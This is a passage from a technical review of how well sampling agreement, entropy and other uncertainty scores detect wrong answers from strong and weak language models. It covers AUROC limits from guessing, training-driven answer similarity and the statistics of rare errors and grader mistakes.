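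Ku concludes that the leading models' errors are deterministic, meaning that the same wrong answer typically appears in all five samples. If so, s would be close to 1 and the detector would be useless. The paper doesn't count the unanimous errors, but its other figures limit how many there can be.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 97.3 percent of first answers (28 wrong) and 99.0 percent of majority answers (10 wrong), and its answers were unanimous on 92.8 percent of questions (962). Taking the majority answer corrected 18 first answers and made no right answers wrong. The answers to those 18 questions cannot have been unanimous, because the first answer was wrong and the majority was right. At most 10 of the 28 first-answer errors were unanimous, so s was at most 0.36.

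If all 10 were unanimous, the remaining 952 unanimous questions had right answers. The 1,009 right first answers then give a = 952/1,009 = 0.94, and the simple detector's AUROC is

½(1 + 0.94 − 0.36) = 0.79

This figure would rise with each of the 10 errors on which the samples disagreed, up to 0.98 if they disagreed on all 10. Disagreement among only five samples was therefore a useful sign of error in GPT-5's first answers, even though 97 percent of those answers were correct. It flagged 75 questions, including at least 18 of the 28 errors.

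The result changes if the system outputs the majority answer. Voting removes the 18 errors that disagreement was certain to catch and leaves 10. If all 10 are unanimous, s = 1, a = 952/1,027 = 0.93 and the AUROC is 0.46. If half are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.72. Ku's description of repeated errors may well be true of these 10, but it cannot be true of most of the 28 errors GPT-5 made before voting.

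The same calculation can be done for the other five large models. The table gives the lowest AUROC consistent with Ku's figures, assuming that as many errors as possible were unanimous.

| Model | Wrong first answers | Corrected by the vote | Lowest AUROC, first answers | Lowest AUROC, majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
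| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 11 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Five models got between 97.1 and 97.6 percent of first answers right, but a vote corrected only 30 percent of DeepSeek-R1's errors, compared with 64 percent of GPT-5's, the lowest and highest shares among the five. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the figures are consistent with most errors being unanimous, as Ku describes.

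The counts are small and may not be stable. In a separate run with one answer per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent, which corresponds to about 12 errors instead of 28. The ten tests also predate the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen some of the questions. Ku also used a newer test of 77 questions that none of the models could have seen. GPT-5 made two errors, both among the 50 logical reasoning questions. Its answers were unanimous on 49 of those 50, so at least one of the errors was unanimous. Two errors are too few to estimate s.

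The value of disagreement between samples depends on how the system uses them. Disagreement can detect many errors in a single answer, but a system that already has five samples can also correct many of those errors by voting. The errors that remain after the vote are the ones on which the model is most consistent, so disagreement is less useful for detecting them.

### The same model with and without reasoning

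Each of Althoubi's ten comparisons uses the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off, which avoids the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between models. The table shows the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical, and the share of mostly wrong problems, which are those where fewer than half of the eight samples were right. In every comparison, reasoning raised the collision index and lowered the share of mostly wrong problems.

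| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong problems, off | Mostly wrong problems, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
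| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with ten options. The spread of errors can decide a majority vote when most samples are wrong. If three of eight samples are right, the vote succeeds when the five wrong answers are scattered and fails when they are all the same. If most samples are right, the vote succeeds however the wrong answers are distributed. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match but left fewer problems where this could affect the vote.

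On MATH-500, the detector lost a little power as accuracy rose, but it still separated right from wrong outputs very well. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model was right in 95.7 percent of its samples and the 32-billion-parameter model in 95.9 percent, and agreement had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94, respectively. With reasoning off, accuracy was about ten points lower and the AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.96.

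A collision index near 0.5 is compatible with such a high AUROC. At that level, two wrong answers to a problem match about half the time, so many problems still have several different wrong answers or a mix of right and wrong ones. Althoubi's records also score each sample separately. The errors therefore probably include wrong samples that a vote would have corrected, as in GPT-5's first answers, and the AUROC for majority answers could be lower. The smaller model got about 170 of 4,000 samples wrong, and most samples were wrong on only about 17 of the 500 problems, so the estimate depends on few problems.

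Reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement more on MMLU-Pro. For the smaller model, the AUROC fell from 0.85 (confidence interval 0.805 to 0.893) to 0.72 (0.665 to 0.794), while accuracy rose from 76 to 83 percent. For the larger model, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.77, while accuracy rose from 81 to 88 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning raised accuracy by about 12 points, but the AUROC stayed near 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

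The range of possible wrong answers probably explains part of the difference between mathematics and multiple choice. A wrong calculation can produce any number, but a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro must be one of nine options, some of them written to attract people who make a common mistake. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched about three quarters of the time on MMLU-Pro and half the time on MATH-500. An operator who tests a detector on open questions should therefore not expect the same performance on multiple choice, even if the model is equally accurate on both.

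Output length, which requires only one sample, also worked as an uncertainty score on mathematics. Althoubi tested four reasoning models that were each right in about 96 percent of their MATH-500 samples and found that longer outputs were more often wrong, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.90. Length did much worse on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across all eight models in the study. A classifier that combined six signals, including length and agreement, did no better on average than agreement alone on benchmarks it had not trained on.

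### Accuracy and AUROC across models

If high accuracy itself weakened the detector, its AUROC should be lower for more accurate models. Althoubi's results for eight models allow a rough check of this on two benchmarks.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPQA-Diamond AUROC | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 39% | 0.61 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 0.67 | 78% | 0.80 |
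| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 51% | 0.74 | 76% | 0.85 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 55% | 0.75 | 74% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57% | 0.77 | 81% | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 61% | 0.80 | 85% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 63% | 0.74 | 83% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 70% | 0.77 | 88% | 0.77 |

Across the eight models, higher accuracy went with a higher AUROC on GPQA-Diamond, the harder benchmark (correlation 0.87), and, less clearly, with a lower AUROC on MMLU-Pro (−0.57). Lucky guesses explain part of the rise on GPQA-Diamond, because a correct guess looks just like a wrong answer. The negative correlation on MMLU-Pro comes largely from the Qwen3 models with reasoning on. Olmo-3-Think-32B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B with reasoning (85 against 83 percent) and also had a much higher AUROC (0.84 against 0.72). Four of the eight models are two sets of weights, each run in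 two modes. The sample is too small to establish a general trend, but it shows that accuracy alone does not predict how well the detector will work.

None of these studies reports an AUROC for a model released since mid-2026. The newest model tested is Claude Opus 4.7, for which Ding reports a correlation on 48 questions. The most accurate results come from GPT-5 and its contemporaries on a single examination. Operators who use a newer model have to measure a and s on their own task.

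### How training makes answers more alike

Post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant, is one reason recent models so often give the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this stage in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between outputs, using numerical representations of the sentences.

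The version that reasons before answering lost 62 percent of the original model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate example answers from only two other models. A version trained on examples from more sources lost 38 percent at this stage and another 23 percent in the next, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, the two versions retained 38 and 34 percent of the original diversity. Versions that had only reinforcement learning retained 93 percent on average, but were much less accurate.

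Less diversity makes the simple detector worse only if it raises s more than a. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in diversity remained among correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Nearly all of the loss on HumanEval therefore came from wrong outputs. They did not measure the diversity of wrong outputs alone, so their results do not give s.

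Their results on majority voting provide some indirect evidence. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the original model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning version's by only 0.4. The reasoning version was already right 93 percent of the time, which left little to gain. But two versions that each solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems still gained different amounts from voting, 15 and 7 points, and the one that gained more had twice as much diversity among its correct answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every version. When a misconception is the model's most likely answer, taking more samples makes that answer look more trustworthy.

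Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning version answer without reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percent, depending on the task, but its answers did not become more diverse. Althoubi, in contrast, found that wrong answers coincided less often with reasoning turned off. The difference may come from the measures, since Karouzos and colleagues compared the overall meaning of all outputs, while Althoubi compared only the final answers of wrong ones. A second measure in the Olmo tests, based on contradictions between outputs, rose on two mathematics datasets when the model skipped its reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this rise to a greater variety of wrong answers, which agrees with Althoubi's result.

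The Olmo experiments suggest that an operator cannot restore useful disagreement just by turning off reasoning, because much of the similarity comes from the trained weights. Higher temperatures may restore some variation, but this helps the detector only if wrong answers vary more than right ones.

### Disagreement on ambiguous questions

A strong model can also give different answers to the same question without making an error, because some questions have more than one right answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word". Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable. A model that gives each answer in half of its samples has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two meanings, although every sample is right.

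Such questions lower a. For the strong model with scattered errors described earlier, which gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, a is 0.98 and the simple detector has an AUROC of 0.89, with about 20 false alarms. If ambiguity causes disagreement on another 8 percent of the right answers, a falls to 0.90 and the AUROC falls only slightly, to 0.85. The detector still catches eight of the ten errors, but it now raises about 99 false alarms, so the reviewer has almost four times as many answers to check.

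Ambiguity is common in ordinary question sets. More than half of the questions behind AmbigQA, a dataset built from real search queries, have several plausible answers, and about 16 percent of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset are ambiguous. A grader that accepts only one answer counts other valid answers as errors, so the detector may appear to find errors when it has found ambiguous questions.

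Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on questions with little ambiguity, but was similar at low and high entropy on highly ambiguous ones. They then trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and combined them according to how ambiguous each question seemed. For some scores, this raised the prediction rejection ratio by more than ten points. That ratio measures how much the remaining answers improve when a system rejects the most uncertain ones. These models were not strong in the sense used here, so how much a nearly perfect model would gain is unknown.

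The method depends on recognising ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy does this poorly because it rises both when a model lacks knowledge and when a question has several right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, it separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, while simple classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. An operator with access to those activations could use them to filter out some false alarms, but one who sees only the text would need another way to identify ambiguous questions.

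## Testing the score on a weak model

A weak model gets most questions wrong, so its operator often wants to find the few answers worth keeping. The AUROC can also measure how well a score identifies these answers, because it does not depend on whether right or wrong answers are rarer. The score's performance depends on how the model arrives at its wrong answers.

Some weak models guess on multiple-choice questions, picking an option more or less at random, so some of their right answers are luck. Others scatter, as when a small model attempts a competition problem and produces a different number each time. Still others repeat one wrong answer because they have learned a misconception or misread the task in the same way in every sample. Guessing limits the AUROC of every score, scattering still allows a good score to detect errors, and repetition causes scores that compare answers to fail.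 Real models mix all three, and one model can guess on one test and scatter on another.

### The guessing ceiling

A lucky guess and an unlucky one come from the same process, so nothing in the model's behaviour tells them apart. Althoubi turned this observation into a limit on the AUROC. Let c be the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 with four options, and let p̄ again be the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. Then p̄ = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

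K = (p̄ − c) / (1 − c)

Of the right answers, a share K/p̄ come from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c/p̄ from luck. An ideal score ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every known one, so those pairs earn 1 point each. A wrong answer paired with a lucky guess earns half a point on average. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

ceiling = K/p̄ + (1 − K)c / (2p̄)

Since (1 − K)c equals p̄ − K, this simplifies to ½(1 + K/p̄). The ceiling depends only on K/p̄, the share of right answers the model actually knew.

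| Accuracy | Known share K, four options | Right answers due to luck, four options | Ceiling, four options | Ceiling, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 78% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 38.6% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.735 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 33% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 22% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The row for 38.6 percent is for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond. Its agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 (confidence interval 0.543 to 0.663). Under Althoubi's assumption, more than half of the model's right answers would be lucky guesses, so the highest AUROC any uncertainty score could have reached is 0.735 rather than a perfect 1.

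The ceiling explains only part of the poor result. The AUROC for agreement was 0.105 above chance, which is 45 percent of the 0.235 between chance and the ceiling. For Olmo-3-Think-32B on the same questions, the AUROC was 0.80 and the ceiling was 0.895, so agreement covered 76 percent of the available range. Gemma-3-12B had the lowest share of the eight models. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, all eight models were right at least 73 percent of the time and the ceilings ranged from 0.980 to 0.992, so guessing cannot explain why Qwen3-8B with reasoning reached an AUROC of only 0.72 there.

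### When the ceiling does not hold

Althoubi found that all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark fell at least 0.094 below their ceilings. He also argues that departures from the assumption can only lower the true limit, which is correct for partial knowledge. If a model can always rule out two of four options and then guesses between the other two, its accuracy is 50 percent and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.83. But no score can do better than 0.5, because the model is equally likely to be right on every question.

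Systematic errors have the opposite effect. A model might answer a quarter of the questions correctly in every sample and always pick a tempting wrong option on the rest. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.5 for its accuracy of 25 percent, but the model never guesses, so a score that detected the tempting options could separate its right and wrong answers perfectly. The formula gives a true upper limit only if the model's chance of being right is at least c on every question.

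Gemma-3-12B probably doesn't meet this condition. If it had guessed uniformly, two wrong answers to the same GPQA question would have matched a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. They matched 62 percent of the time, so on some questions where the model appears to guess, it favors a particular wrong option. This helps explain why agreement fell short of 0.735, and it means a different kind of score might exceed that figure.

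*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example that looks more like uniform guessing. Qwen 0.5B answered a four-option question with D, and the entropy of its token probabilities was zero to three decimal places. Five sampled answers were then D, A, B, D and C, which have a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats. That exceeded the system's threshold, so the system passed the question to a model six times larger, which correctly answered B.

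The two measurements are hard to reconcile, because a model that gives D nearly all the probability should produce D in nearly every sample. The samples probably came from a different temperature or prompt. The example also does not show that semantic entropy can find this model's errors. A model that guesses on every question has high entropy whether its guess is right or wrong, so the operator can learn from the score that the model is unsuited to the test, but not which of its answers to keep.

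### Questions without a list of options

When a question has many possible answers, lucky guesses become rare and the ceiling rises towards 1. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model that solves 2 percent of such problems has a ceiling of 0.975, compared with 0.549 for a model that gets 27 percent of four-option questions right. Real guesses are better than uniform ones. If a model could narrow each unsolved problem to ten plausible numbers and guess among them, c would be 0.1, and the ceiling at 23 percent accuracy would be 0.81.

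A high ceiling on AUROC helps only if the model's right answers repeat more often than its wrong ones. The table compares the two answer formats for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in Ding's audit, and also includes the two larger models on AIME. The highest possible AUROC is calculated from the correlation as before.

| Model | Questions | Majority answers right | Average agreement | Correlation of agreement with correctness | Highest AUROC | Guessing ceiling |
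|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 40% | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 23% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 24% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 17% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Nano was right less often on AIME than on GPQA, but its agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME. On GPQA, half of its entries had agreement of at least 0.8, and half of those were wrong, compared with 60 percent of all entries. Flagging the entries below 0.8 would give an AUROC of about 0.60. The difference between the formats is large but uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the correlations overlap (0.07 to 0.34 on GPQA and 0.25 to 0.64 on AIME). The questions also differ in subject, so the number of possible answers may not be the only cause. A cleaner test would ask the same model the same questions with and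 without answer options.

Nano was not just guessing on GPQA. Its agreement averaged 0.76, while fifty uniform guesses among four options would give about 0.3. But many of its repeated errors depended on how participants worded the prompt. Only 9 percent of the questions produced high agreement with few correct samples for every participant, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1's result on AIME shows that an open answer space does not guarantee a good detector. The model answered the same problems as mini with the same average agreement, but the correlation was much weaker, so relatively more of its agreement must have been on wrong answers.

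Wrong answers also scatter at low accuracy in Althoubi's results on AIME. The two Gemma models and the two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off got between 19 and 24 percent of their samples right. Across 90 problems, the Qwen3 models gave 292 and 324 distinct answers, and two wrong answers to the same problem rarely matched. The entropy of the sampled answers had an AUROC of at least 0.60 for every model on every benchmark, including these four. That minimum is low, but it means entropy still detected errors better than chance at about 20 percent accuracy.

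### Weak models that repeat a wrong answer

Models learn many of the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA's questions from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models internally represent correctness, reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on these questions. With five answers sampled per question, average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the samples usually had the same meaning whether they were right or wrong.

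*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. How much this harms error detection depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 20 percent of questions and 80 percent of its right answers are unanimous. If half of all unanimous answers are wrong, then only 20 percent of the wrong answers are unanimous, and a detector that flags every non-unanimous answer has an AUROC of 0.80. Unanimity raises the chance that this model's answer is right from 20 to 50 percent. If a model is right half the time and half of its unanimous answers are wrong, right and wrong answers are unanimous equally often, and the AUROC is 0.5.

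Computer programs allow repeated errors to be studied in detail, because running them shows whether they do the same thing. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 programs for each task and ran them on up to 20 inputs, some typical and some extreme, such as zero or an empty list. For each pair of programs, they recorded the share of inputs on which both gave the same result. They put these shares in a matrix, divided it by the number of programs and computed the entropy of its eigenvalues, which they divided by ln 100 to get a score from 0 to 1. If the programs fall into groups that agree on every input within a group and on none between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample. The score is then semantic entropy divided by ln 100, with programs grouped by behaviour instead of meaning.

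One task asked for the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model specialised in code, wrote programs that returned even integers instead, so they could return 10 or 12, which are not digits. The example in the prompt fitted both readings. The score was 0.0485, about what 94 identical programs and 6 others would give, and none passed. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model misread the task because requests for even integers are more common in training data, but they did not test this.

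DeepSeek-Coder was weak on this one task, although 66 percent of its programs passed on the benchmark as a whole. The example therefore applies to stronger models too, because a model with a low average error rate can still be consistently wrong about a particular request.

### Majority votes on hard science questions

Repeated wrong answers also affect majority voting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at temperature 0.7. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. It still raised overall accuracy, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

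These results are compatible because Bahuguna counts a question as harmed whenever voting lowers the chance of a right answer, even slightly. If 20 percent of a model's samples are right but a wrong option wins the vote, that chance falls from 20 percent to zero. If 50 percent are right and the right option wins, the chance rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. Nearly every question with a wrong majority answer counts as harmed, because nearly every question has at least one right sample among the 64. Qwen's majority was wrong on about 125 questions, and voting harmed 112 of them. The other 13 or so had no right samples. Voting still raised total accuracy a little.

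Agreement did worse as an uncertainty score in Bahuguna's results. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 percent of the time, which was lower than on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75 percent agreed and otherwise drew 64. The rule used less computation, and its accuracy was within 0.002 of always using 64 samples.

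Bahuguna leaves open why agreement failed to detect errors. Althoubi proposes that reasoning makes errors more alike, but neither Qwen nor Llama was trained as a reasoning model. The guessing ceiling offers a partial explanation. At the models' single-sample accuracies, the ceiling is 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Llama, so even an ideal score would detect errors poorly if the models were guessing. Guessing alone would not make Llama's high-agreement answers less accurate than its low-agreement ones, but repeated errors or chance could. In the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm the results, Llama's highest-agreement group contained only 21 questions, and the majority answer was right for three of them.

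In a second run with Qwen, Bahuguna tested the probability of the answer itself by measuring the margin, the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the next most likely letter. Even among samples that disagreed with the majority, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, which made the chosen letter at least about 700 million times as probable as the next. By the time the model writes the letter, the preceding text has already settled the answer.

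The margin was still weakly related to correctness across questions. The share of samples with a margin above 10 nats was 5.9 percentage points higher among right samples than among wrong ones. When Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The margin therefore could not help choose among Qwen's conflicting answers to the same question.

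### Low scores and reversed scores in code

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 uncertainty scores on programs from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The programs were answers to two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and counted as right if they passed the tests. The best score for each combination of model and task set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no score was best for every combination. These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of 17, picked after the results were known.

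The models passed between 34 and 78 percent of these tasks, so low accuracy was not the main obstacle. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each MBPP+ task, most tasks were either solved reliably or never solved. The tasks therefore differed enough for a good score to separate likely successes from likely failures.

Several of the scores compared the text of programs, which may have been the wrong thing to measure, because two programs can look different but behave identically, or differ by one symbol and do opposite things. Ren and colleagues compared behaviour instead and got better results on a weak model, Mistral-7B, which passed only 31 to 40 percent of tasks across four benchmarks.

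| Benchmark | Mistral-7B pass rate | AUROC, behaviour | AUROC, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 31% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| HumanEval | 37% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| CodeNet | 38% | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| QuixBugs | 40% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Ren and colleagues labelled a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passed, so these AUROCs, unlike the others, measure how well the score finds tasks that the model cannot do at all. A task with one passing program counts as solved, even though the other 99 failed. QuixBugs also has only 40 tasks. But the behavioural score correlated strongly with the pass rate for single programs, at −0.74 on MBPP and −0.85 on CodeNet. A model that fails most tasks can therefore still produce a useful signal. Greater accuracy did not guarantee a better one, though. Qwen2.5-7B passed 75 percent of HumanEval, twice Mistral's rate, but its AUROC was only 0.64.

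The weakest results in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study come from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that rely heavily on software libraries. CodeLlama passed 6.5 percent of them and QwenCoder 8.2 percent. Both models gave their wrong programs higher average token probabilities than their right ones, 0.956 against 0.943 for CodeLlama and 0.920 against 0.897 for QwenCoder. For both models, none of the 10 percent of programs with the highest confidence scores passed. None of CodeLlama's top quarter passed either, although a random quarter would contain about 19 passing programs.

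Rathnasuriya and Yang did not compute AUROCs for BigCodeBench because some models had so few passing programs. If the confidence scores of CodeLlama's right and wrong programs followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, the AUROC would be about 0.38. An operator who kept the programs with the highest confidence would do worse than one who chose at random. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to about 0.62, but only someone with labelled outputs would know to do that. The two stronger models, which passed 21 and 24 percent of the tasks, did not show this reversal, but their right and wrong programs had almost the same average confidence.

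The direction can also change when developers update a model. On MBPP+, the original version of DeepSeek-Coder was more confident in its failures, with an AUROC of 0.44. After it was trained to follow instructions, it was slightly more confident in its successes, with an AUROC of 0.57. The same kind of training made OpenCoder more confident in its failing programs, while its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. An operator who adopts a new version of a weak model therefore needs to recheck both the direction and the strength of the score.

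## Measuring the detector when one class is rare

A low AUROC can mean that a score does not separate right outputs from wrong ones, or that the test had too few outputs of one kind to show whether it does. A small sample can also produce a high AUROC by chance. The true AUROC need not change as errors become rare, but the estimate becomes less precise, and grading mistakes distort it more.

### Eight errors on GPQA-Diamond

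In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was right on 96 percent of GPQA-Diamond. The model therefore got about eight of the 198 questions wrong. Suppose someone tests an uncertainty score on these answers and finds an AUROC of 0.80. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of such a figure in 1982. If A is the AUROC, w the number of wrong outputs and r the number of right ones, then

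SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr)

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong outputs both score higher than one random right output, and Q₂ is the chance that one wrong output scores higher than two right ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are 0.667 and 0.711 when A is 0.80. With eight wrong outputs and 190 right ones,

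SE² = (0.16 + 0.19 + 13.44) / 1,520 = 0.0091

and the standard error is 0.095. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.99, so the score could be mediocre or nearly perfect. A useless score would exceed 0.70 on the same test about once in 40 tries.

The third term makes up nearly all of the sum. Dividing it by wr gives about 0.071/w, so the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of errors, and adding right answers barely improves it. A margin of about ±0.05 requires roughly 115 errors. A model with 96 percent accuracy makes that many on about 2,900 questions, and one with 99 percent accuracy on about 11,400.

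A weak model with eight right answers and 190 wrong ones has the same difficulty in reverse.

| Outputs in the rarer class, out of 198 | Standard error if they are the wrong ones | Standard error if they are the right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.095 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.118 |

The last two columns differ because the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that uncertainty scores vary more among wrong outputs than among right ones. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the standard error with eight outputs in the rarer class would be 0.079 in both columns. On a weak model, scores may instead vary more among right answers, since the model may produce some of them reliably and others by luck. The larger figure, 0.095, is then safer to use.

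A confidence interval helps to distinguish a poor detector from one tested on too few errors. Suppose a model is 96 percent accurate and the detector's AUROC is 0.55. With eight errors and 190 right answers, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.76, so the uncertainty score could be useless or fairly useful. With 200 errors and 4,800 right answers, the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.59, which is narrow enough for the operator to conclude that the score is poor.

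An AUROC estimate can also be precise when a low percentage of answers are right. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed no AUROC for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, but with about 74 passing programs, the standard error would be at most about 0.03 if the AUROC were 0.80.

Many researchers compute the interval with the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw outputs from the test at random, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, and compute its AUROC. They repeat this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of these AUROCs. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by medical language models, reports intervals about 0.01 wide, such as 0.837 to 0.848 for Llama 3.1. By the formula above, intervals this narrow require thousands of outputs of each kind.

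The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few errors. If all eight wrong outputs score higher than every right one, every resample also has an AUROC of 1, and the interval has zero width. When a test includes several samples per question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, because wrong samples from the same question are not independent errors.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The AUROC compares outputs the grader labelled wrong with outputs it labelled right. Let A now be the true AUROC, f₁ the share of outputs labelled wrong that are in fact right, and f₂ the share of outputs labelled right that are in fact wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, a random pair falls into one of four groups, depending on which of its two labels are correct.

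| Output labelled wrong | Output labelled right | Probability | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly wrong | truly right | (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | A |
| truly right | truly right | f₁(1 − f₂) | ½ |
| truly wrong | truly wrong | (1 − f₁)f₂ | ½ |
| truly right | truly wrong | f₁f₂ | 1 − A |

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, add up these four terms. Their sum simplifies to

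observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − f₁ − f₂)

Grading mistakes therefore pull the AUROC towards 0.5. How far depends on the model's accuracy, because when one class is rare, even a small share of mislabeled outputs from the common class can outnumber it. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.90 and the grader mislabels 2 percent of right outputs and 2 percent of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Recorded errors that are false | Observed AUROC |
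|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 2% | 0.88 |
| 70% | 69.2% | 5% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 88.4% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 98% | 96.1% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 67% | 0.63 |

A model that is right 98 percent of the time gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000. The grader records almost all of these as errors, but it also records about 20 of the 980 right answers as errors. About half of the recorded errors are then false, which makes an excellent detector look mediocre. The model's recorded accuracy is 96 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra's on GPQA-Diamond. If a few of that test's reference answers were wrong, half of Astra's eight recorded errors could be false too.

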